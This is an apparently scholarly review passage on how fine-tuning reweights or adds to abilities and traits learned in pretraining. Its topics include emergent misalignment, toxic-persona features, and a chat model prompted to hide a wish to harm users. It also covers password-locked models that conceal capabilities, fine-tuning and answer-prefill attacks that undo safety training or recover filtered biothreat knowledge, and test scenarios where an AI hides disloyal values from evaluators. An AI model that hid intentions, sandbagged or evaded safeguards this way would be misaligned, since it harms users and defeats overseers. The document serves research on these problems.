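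The arithmetic predicts too large an effect. At 1.5 per example, 6,000 examples would make a malicious speaker a certainty, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers 80% of the time. One possible reason is that the base model also learned to imitate careless programmers, who write insecure code just as readily as malicious ones but mean no harm. The examples would then leave the odds between careless and malicious speakers unchanged. If careless speakers were four times as common to begin with, the malicious share would never exceed 20%, however long the training. Nobody has measured these prior odds, so the agreement with the observed rate shows only that the account can accommodate it.

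Inoculation is also less reliable than a ratio of exactly 1 would suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which it cut the misalignment of GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common countermeasures can leave the misalignment in place until a cue in the prompt sets it off, which this report calls masking. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf found that the educational framing gave no protection in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Misaligned answers reached 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the plain insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

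### Three explanations of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning may simply wear away the alignment training and expose the base model, which is a simpler explanation than a change of speaker. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and a chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. In one test, each version assigned probabilities to the words of an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The chat model gave the words sharply lower probabilities as the sentence became more unethical. The base model and the insecure-code model both gave them higher probabilities, in similar patterns. Giordani concludes that the insecure-code model returned to earlier behaviour rather than learning something new.

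Giordani also reports that identical code produces gradients that push the weights in roughly opposite directions under the two framings. This may overstate the difference, because Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which can make two groups look opposed when they mostly agree. Nadaf found that the first training step on plain insecure code pushed a model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more strongly than the first step on the educational version.

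According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning strengthens a specific bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this character using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features. They built the autoencoder from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, then checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They named the feature with the most control over misalignment "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining documents, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

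Wang and colleagues also rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. The model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, though the reward was only a number, with no description of a persona.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Speaker conditioning can explain this, because a villainous answer to a user's question is much stronger evidence about who the Assistant is than a story about a villain.

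Nadaf tested the persona explanation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by removing and adding persona directions in the model's activity. To find these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same text with two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and compared the resulting activity. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked learning from that data altogether, not just the spread to other behaviour. Nadaf took the directions from a chat model, so it is unclear whether they come from pretraining.

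Schreiber and Goldstein favour a third explanation, that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, it usually appeared after the model had learned the task. Stopping early avoided it in five of the seven while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment.

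Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and so early that no stopping point avoided the effect while keeping 90% of what the training taught. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about harm. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful that early stopping is a dependable remedy, because they saw no simple link between learning the task and becoming misaligned in their own runs on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

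### Observations that separate the explanations

Base models are a good test of the erosion explanation because they have no alignment training to erode. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and on secure code. The insecure version gave misaligned answers at a high rate and the secure version did not. The insecure code must therefore have pushed the model towards misalignment rather than simply releasing misalignment that was already there. The rates are uncertain because the models replied to everything with code, and a program that displays an invitation to join a cult could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in two other base models, but in only one of two runs for each model.

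GPT-4o trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but still refused most harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so, but did not become broadly misaligned. If both kinds of training simply wore away alignment, refusals and general good behaviour should have declined together.

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model. This rules out the loss of refusal training as the main cause. Fine-tuning could still have eroded other effects of post-training, because this model had also been trained as a helpful assistant and was not broadly misaligned beforehand. In their reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. That makes sense if the starting distribution matters more when a model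 learns from its own answers.

One result from Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments favours erosion. Models that began with higher alignment scores tended to lose more points (a correlation of −0.60). But those models also had more points to lose, and Schreiber and Goldstein accept that they may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Nadaf's most useful comparison keeps the amount of bad data fixed and varies how many subjects it covers. If misalignment were a by-product of many small changes to the weights, spreading the data over four subjects should reduce it. Speaker conditioning predicts an increase, because bad advice on one subject could come from someone ignorant only about that subject, but bad advice on four is harder to explain innocently. Spreading the data did increase misalignment, and produced more of it than merging the effects of separate training on each subject.

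Late onset is the main evidence for overtraining, and it does not favour either of the other explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after 1,024 examples without becoming measurably misaligned. Speaker conditioning can produce the same delay if each example raises the odds of a malicious speaker by only about 0.45%, because odds that start at 1 to 99 then become even after roughly 1,024 examples. Developers can use overtraining to predict when misalignment is likely to appear, but it does not explain why more practice at writing insecure code should lead a model to praise dictators.

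The persona explanation therefore has the best support, and erosion may also contribute, but it is probably too simple to say that the model adopts a single, coherent villain persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. A deceptive character would also claim to be aligned, so self-descriptions can't settle whether the persona is coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to simulate characters, which would be a form of rewriting.

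In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining included extra stories about good AIs started out better behaved than the others, but they still became misaligned after the same kinds of fine-tuning.

### Reading hidden intentions with a base model

If post-training selects a character the base model learned in pretraining, the base model should recognise that character's writing. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this with Olmo 3 7B. A hidden system prompt told the chat version that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and so should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram filtered out any answer that looked suspicious, and the rest read like ordinary advice.

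The base model never saw the hidden prompt. Amram placed each answer after a short description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and again after a neutral description, and calculated the probability the base model assigned to the answer in each case. This probability is p(y|x,h) in the formula for speaker conditioning. One answer gives little evidence, so Amram summed the log ratios of the two probabilities over 30 answers.

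The results are in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen set of secretly harmful answers scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary set. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Comparison, 30 answers each | Olmo base model | GPT-4.1 as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Secret harm and no hidden prompt | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm and secret friendship | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Amram also asked the chat model that had written the answers to distinguish those written under a secret-harm prompt from those written with no hidden prompt. Its AUC was 0.36, even lower than GPT-4.1's. The signal also carried over between model families. Qwen's base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers, while Qwen's chat model scored 0.61 even when given the exact hidden prompts.

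The 0.94 somewhat overstates the result. A description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention did equally well (0.95), but it was mostly detecting that a system prompt existed, since it also picked out answers from a model that had only been told to love owls. The comparison between harm and friendship is the better test, because both prompts contain a secret and share almost all of their wording.

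This is good evidence that base models link a speaker's intentions to subtle features of the speaker's writing. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the intentions came from a prompt rather than from training. Amram also found that the base model's ratios overstate the evidence, so anyone who put them straight into Bayes' rule would be too confident about who was speaking.

### Traits from characters in stories

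*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a harder case for the persona selection model. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after someone insulted them. In conversations on new subjects, the Assistant then gave harmful advice 16% of the time after a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9%.

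The trait does not have to appear in a character's words. In another experiment with a different model, Kimi-K2.6, the helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. After training on neutral stories, the Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 43% of the time. The share rose to 66% when the characters seemed to like spreadsheets and fell to 16% when they seemed to dislike them.

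Characters who resemble the Assistant have the most influence. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also trained a model with the two animals swapped. On average, the Assistant copied the helpful characters about 50% of the time and the dismissive ones about 10%. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the preference. The pattern largely held for DeepSeek-V3.1 Base too, so the Assistant's post-training did not create it. This pattern may also explain why documents about villains, who are unlike the Assistant, had so little effect in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues.

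The researchers then used this effect to find out what kind of person the Assistant resembles. They gave otherwise identical characters mugs and sweatshirts from different universities. The Assistant adopted the quirks of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time, and those of the other characters 21.7% of the time.

Speaker conditioning in its simple form does not predict these results. The stories describe other people, so they give little evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining text also probably contains few helpful advisers who bring up bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, so training had little chance to make such a speaker more probable. A looser Bayesian account could still work if the model learns something about helpful people in general and applies it to the Assistant as one of them. On that account the quirk is new, but the model inherits its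 sense of which characters are alike from pretraining. The effect in the base model became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary pretraining text, so it may be small in the training of real assistants.

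## Capabilities present before fine-tuning and after suppression

The Bayesian view makes two predictions about abilities such as solving equations or writing programs. If fine-tuning reweights behaviours a model already has, the skills it gains should have been present at low probability in the model it started from. Skills that developers train away should also still be in the model. The two predictions need separate evidence, because a network could learn new skills easily and still be bad at losing old ones.

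### Rare abilities and absent ones

A test that allows one try per problem can't distinguish a skill the model lacks from one it rarely shows. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a pass@1 of 0.2% and a pass@1000 of about 86%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β at 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model has about 22,000 times the base's odds of a correct answer. Reweighting alone therefore raises the odds from 1:499 to about 44:1, and pass@1 from 0.2% to 98%.

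Average pass@k over many problems can also show losses that average pass@1 hides. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of tries, and after training it solves eight of them in 90% of tries and the other two never. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but average pass@100 falls from about 99% to 80%.

| Tries per problem | Solved by the base | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
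| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

A model at the exact optimum would still be able to solve those two problems if they were in the training set, because the formula always raises the odds of a correct answer. A fall in pass@k on training problems therefore means training has not reached the posterior.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For mathematics, they used the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also tested programming and problems with images, starting from models that had already had some post-training.

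The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the competition problems that their trained versions could.

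By contrast, the curve for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above the base's throughout. We would expect this if the examples in supervised fine-tuning can supply methods that the base lacks, since the supervised objective has no term for the prior.

Most of these results come from training without a KL penalty, and the Bayesian formula only covers training with one. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. The exact optimum of the penalised objective would have kept the base's full variety of correct answers on the training problems, so the formula doesn't explain the loss of variety. The trained models' skills look inherited, but the training did not reweight them as Bayes' rule would.

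Pass@k can mislead at large k because wrong reasoning sometimes produces a right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it did so for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

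Newer work reaches a similar conclusion about models that already reason at length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. The study divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: the model more often answers before it runs out of tokens.
- Reliability: it is more often right once it finishes.
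- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse.

When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. More tokens could often replace the training. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. When the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

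Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Eight tries is a lenient test of whether an ability is new, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight about two times in three. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on resampling or reading.

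### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

One reply is that average pass@k is a poor measure of new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually samples only about eight answers per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, which makes pass@256 nearly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

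Early in this training, the model solved some problems that the base had failed in all 256 tries, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base's on difficult benchmarks. These results show that a model can gain on some problems while its average falls. They are weaker evidence of new skills, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The updates that raised pass@256 also used only wrong answers. They could make those answers less likely and so shift probability to others, which is a kind of reweighting.

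Longer training might expand a model's capabilities further, and the usual example is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), its developers report that capabilities kept expanding on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. Yang's comparison includes a later version, ProRL v2, and attributes its whole gain on physics at its own token limit to finishing more answers within that limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project that cancelled a long run after the model from a short run solved 19 of 30 problems with 64 tries at each, while the base solved 20. That was a reasonable budget decision, but the result is not much evidence about ProRL because the test used so few problems and did not involve prolonged training.

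The kind of task also seems to matter. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained to use tools could solve five comparison questions that its base could not solve in 64 tries, but could not solve one that its base could. On pure mathematics, which was not in the training data, it gained three problems and lost three.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence for new abilities, because the researchers controlled what the model had seen in pretraining. They trained a small network from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, in which one rule might turn "dff" into "b". In reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit. The reward depended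 only on the format and the final symbol.

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems from those groups within 16 tries. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The network first got better at the single rules, and shortcuts overtook them after about 12,500 training iterations. Shortcuts did not reliably develop when the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive reductions, even in a version with a similar total number of reductions.

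Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits too long for this method, even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. Every success used a valid shortcut. One kind of shortcut worked on seven of nine test circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it.

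Reweighting remains possible despite the failures at 1,024 tries. No success in 32 problems with 1,024 tries each is compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 11,000, which the formula could raise to about two in three at β = 0.1. The record of how the shortcuts developed is stronger evidence against reweighting. The network learned from problems it could already solve and applied what it learned to problems it could not, and the formula does not describe such generalisation. "Inherited" fits the individual steps better than the complete method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise reports 13 internal features for reasoning that were near zero early in reinforcement learning and became active by the end.

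### Rewards for partial progress

A model can learn from a reward for correct answers only if it sometimes answers correctly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests this by training models to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, so it earned no reward and training had no effect.

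Rewarding partial progress raised success rates more than rewarding only correct final answers. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and reached 10% when only the exact quotation earned a reward, but nearly 50% when the reward depended on how close its answer was. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training that also gave credit for steps of the known solution.

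A pass@1 of 3.9% gives the base model a pass@128 of about 99%, so the AIME problem was already within its reach, although the paper presents the result as a case of reinforcement learning going beyond the base's pass@k. Increasing the odds of a correct solution from 0.04 to nearly 12 takes less than six nats of evidence, well within what the formula allows at β = 0.1. The experiment does show that training with a better reward can find a rare solution much faster, but the reward was built from the known solution to a single problem, so it already contained a good deal of information about what to write.

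At the other extreme, the same paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and the model's accuracy in mathematics improved. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from ability the model already had. The effect depends on the starting model, though. The same kind of training lowered an Olmo 3 model's score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

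### How much information a new skill needs

If a skill is already present, a model should need very little information to start using it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measure. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss, which is the number of bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost with the finished model:

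EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

EDL stands for excess description length. It estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed from the data.

Two models could both start at a loss of 1 bit per yes-or-no question and end at 0.1 bits. If one gets there after a single example, its EDL is 0.9 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 450 bits. Tests before and after training would give both models the same scores, but the first probably had the skill already.

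Experiments support the distinction between abilities a model already has and those it must learn. *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from one example are sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

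A low EDL does not always mean the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can settle many bits of uncertainty about which rule applies, and that learning the answer format can produce rapid early gains. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so it is most useful for comparing models trained in the same way, including a control model known to lack the skill.

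### Experts near the pretrained weights

Something similar to the reweighting of outputs may be true of weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested each altered copy. The share of copies that beat the original on a given task rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies were specialists, so a change that helped with mathematics might make the model worse at chemistry. This specialisation also increased with model size.

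Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They make, for example, 5,000 copies of the model with random changes to its weights, keep the 50 that do best on a small training set, and let those 50 vote on each answer. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. The method uses no gradients, so the training data affect the result only through the choice of copies. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits, which is very little compared with the model's billions of parameters.

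This suggests that a large pretrained model needs very little change to produce useful behaviour. But the comparison is partly unfair, because it set a vote among 50 models against a single answer from a conventionally trained model. The conventionally trained models also improved when their results were decided by a vote over 50 answers. Some of the gain also came from better formatting. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

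The method failed on networks without pretraining and on very small models, and its gains levelled off as the number of copies grew. Gan and Isola leave open how far the method could go beyond the original model's abilities. Many of their starting models had also been instruction-tuned, so the region around their weights is not a product of pretraining alone.

### Whether "elicitation" still fits heavily post-trained models

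The largest models in the studies by Yue and colleagues, Yang, and Gan and Isola have 32 billion parameters. These studies don't cover the frontier models of late 2026, and there are reasons to doubt that "elicitation" describes those models equally well.

Whether a skill counts as inherited depends on the model that reinforcement learning starts from. All 20 of Yang's models had already learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning began, often by imitating a stronger model. Reinforcement learning may have drawn out skills that this earlier post-training had taught, and it would be a mistake to call those skills inherited from pretraining, especially as Yue and colleagues found that imitation widens the range of problems a model can solve.

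Repeated training also weakens the limits in the Bayesian formula. *What Broke & Why* notes that ProRL periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty no longer ties the model to its original base. If the base gives an answer once in 100 million tries and β is 0.1, one full round of reweighting raises the answer's probability to about 0.02%, and a second round starting from that result raises it to about 83%. Both rounds are exact Bayesian updates, but saying that the base already had the ability isn't very informative.

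In practice, a model would almost never sample such an answer in the first round, so the answer's probability would have to rise through practice on easier problems, as it did in the symbol-replacement experiment. We should therefore most expect new abilities from long sequences of training on increasingly difficult tasks. "Elicitation" still describes short reinforcement learning runs on small open models well, but it is probably too narrow a term for everything done to turn a base model into a current commercial product.

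### Abilities that fine-tuning suppresses

A model that fails a test after fine-tuning may have lost the ability or may only have stopped using it. To study the second case, researchers build password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the poor code of a much weaker model when the password was missing. Either supervised fine-tuning on a few good answers or reinforcement learning restored most of its performance without the password.

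*The Elicitation Game* compares ways to recover abilities hidden in this way. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked reasonably well, but directly altering the model's internal activity did not.

These results show that a low score is poor evidence that an ability is gone. But a password-locked model is trained to use the ability when the password appears, so the training practically guarantees that the ability is hidden rather than removed. Unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to lose particular knowledge, does not require the model to keep that knowledge, so it could in principle remove more.

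The speed of recovery alone can't show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it, because a capable model may also learn unfamiliar facts quickly. A better test is to retrain the model on only part of what was unlearned. Suppose a model could correctly answer four-option questions about 1,000 unrelated facts before unlearning, and now scores 25%, which is chance. Researchers retrain it on 500 of the facts and test it on the other 500. If its score on those rises to 80%, the knowledge must still have been in its weights, since the retraining did not supply it. If the score stays at 25%, the knowledge may be gone, or this retraining may have failed to restore access to it. Recovery after training on an unrelated subject would be even clearer evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed.

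*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* includes an experiment in which suppression was hard to reverse. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make the correct answer to an AIME problem as unlikely as possible. The model then never gave that answer in 128 tries, even after training with a reward for partial progress. The same reward had brought the unsuppressed model to 92.2%. The suppressed model's average reward still climbed to about 0.6, so it learned or recovered some intermediate steps.

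This doesn't show that the suppression erased anything. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model samples, and the suppression had made the answer extremely rare. Supervised fine-tuning on the answer would avoid this problem, but it would also give the model the answer, so success wouldn't show that the model had remembered it. Suppression can even make the answer harder to find through reinforcement learning than if the model had never seen it, because a model that hasn't learned to avoid the answer might still sample it by chance.

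Suppression can also leave traces that make relearning easier, as Huang and colleagues showed for reversed behaviours in their rehearsal priming experiments. Those experiments did not test factual knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about unlearning.

A model whose abilities were suppressed by fine-tuning therefore differs from one that never learned them, at least for the password-locked skills and the behaviours in those experiments. Whether this is also true of unlearned knowledge depends on the unlearning method and on how thoroughly someone tries to recover the knowledge. The right test compares the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge, for example because its developers filtered it out of the pretraining data. If the unlearned model needs 5 bits of information to regain a skill and the comparison model needs 400 to learn it, most of the skill had survived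 unlearning.

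## Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep the fine-tuning fixed

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. This can show that a behaviour survived, but not why. A cleaner test is to pretrain several copies of a model on different text and then give them all the same fine-tuning. Any difference in their final behaviour must come from pretraining or from chance variation between runs.

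The size of the difference between the fine-tuned models matters too, since models with too little fine-tuning would also differ. Output reweighting predicts that the ratio between two bases' odds of a behaviour stays the same after the same fine-tuning. Few researchers can afford to test this. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000, and its researchers trained each version only once.

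### Models that never saw the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that someone could misuse. The models trained without those documents provide a comparison that research on unlearning needs. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from the final phase. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats.

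The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general ability. The attack is the fixed update in this experiment, and its effect depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining. This is good evidence that post-training safeguards mostly suppress knowledge. If they had erased it, the attack should have been about as slow on those models as on the filtered ones.

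The filtered models lacked the removed information but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

A model may also infer what a filter has removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on text about an invented medical world. They removed every sentence that named a harmful effect and then a drug that causes it, but kept the sentences that listed each drug's harmful effects. After safety training, the network refused direct requests for a drug that would cause harm. But when the researchers supplied the first token of the answer, 31% of these requests succeeded, rising to 43% after harmless further fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell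 from 73% to 54%. An answer can therefore have substantial probability under the pretrained prior even if nothing like it appeared in the pretraining text.

### Crossing base models with instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets each, with three random seeds per combination. They used existing models because they judged it too expensive to pretrain one model on several corpora. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a choice depends on irrelevant wording.

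Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

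Even the best of these groupings is loose. The two bases also differ in size and architecture, so the result can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the network. And the fine-tuning was fairly light, which may have favoured the base. It trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of the 15 million examples in one dataset.

Itzhak and colleagues also measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, the two base models scored almost the same, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After each model's original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the instruction datasets were swapped, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. A base model can therefore pass on a tendency that barely shows in its own answers, so testing it before fine-tuning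 may not reveal everything the fine-tuned model will inherit.

### Pretraining on documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* applies the full design to alignment. It defines a base model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that the model shows when asked to play a certain character, in this case an AI assistant.

The researchers pretrained four models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents are news reports, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned action or the aligned one.

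The test consists of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The tests after post-training used a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct.

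| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | Base, textbook questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% | 40% | 31% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% | 22% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 21% | 40% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

The effect of the aligned documents survived post-training. The odds of a misaligned choice were about 8 times as high with ordinary pretraining data as with aligned documents before post-training, and about 4.9 times as high afterwards. Exact output reweighting would have left the ratio for any single question unchanged, but averages over thousands of questions need not follow that rule, and supervised fine-tuning has no term for the prior anyway. The result fits partial inheritance better than exact reweighting.

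Post-training may also have done little to change these choices. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, whereas the questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself. *Alignment Pretraining* uses this mismatch to explain why the model with aligned documents did not improve further. Models can also get a low score without aligned documents. Other developers' models had not seen the synthetic documents, yet with the same system prompt Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 19% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 8%.

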